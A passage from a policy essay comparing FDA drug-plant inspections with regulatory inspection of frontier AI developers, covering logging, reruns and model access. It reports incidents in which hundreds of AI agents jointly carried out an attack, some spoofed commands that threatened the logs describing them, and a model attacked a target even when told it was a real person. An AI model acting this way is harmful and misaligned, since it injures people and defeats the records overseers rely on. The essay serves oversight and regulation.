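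Whatever the penalty, the company needs to know what it did wrong. A drug plant that receives a Form 483 gets a list of faults it can fix. If the government holds back an AI developer's model on unspecified criteria, the developer can only guess what was wrong, and its competitors lose a chance to learn from the mistake.

### Fewer sites and better records

In some ways AI developers are easier to inspect than drug plants. FDA's catalog has 5,953 sites, about 26 for every post in its main pool of drug investigators. If a regulator had 48 inspectors for eight frontier developers, it could keep six at each of them all year. Nobody would have to rank the companies by risk, so the selection effects that complicate the drug studies would mostly disappear. (Comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones would become impossible too, since there wouldn't be any of the latter.)

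An AI developer's records are also far more detailed than a drug plant's. Workers at a drug plant choose what to write down, while an AI developer can automatically log every command an agent runs and the reasoning the model writes out as it works. METR was able to reconstruct a multi-day attack by hundreds of agents and quote the reasoning some of them wrote when they joined it. The spoofed commands show that such logs need protection from the agents they describe. Resets of the agents' computing environments also wiped records of some of their recent activity, though METR estimates that it still had a bit over 90% of what they did on the message board.

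Drug inspectors can't go back and watch a bad batch being made, but AI evaluators can put a model in the same situation again, even hundreds of times, and change one detail. The UK institute did this after its July incident. The model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, which is evidence against the idea that it had simply mistaken the victim for part of the test.

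Reruns have two main limits. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance depends partly on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and tracks its work. An evaluator who reruns a test with a different harness may get a different result. The evaluator also needs access to the model. METR couldn't query the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible, but a regulator could require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can run under secure conditions.
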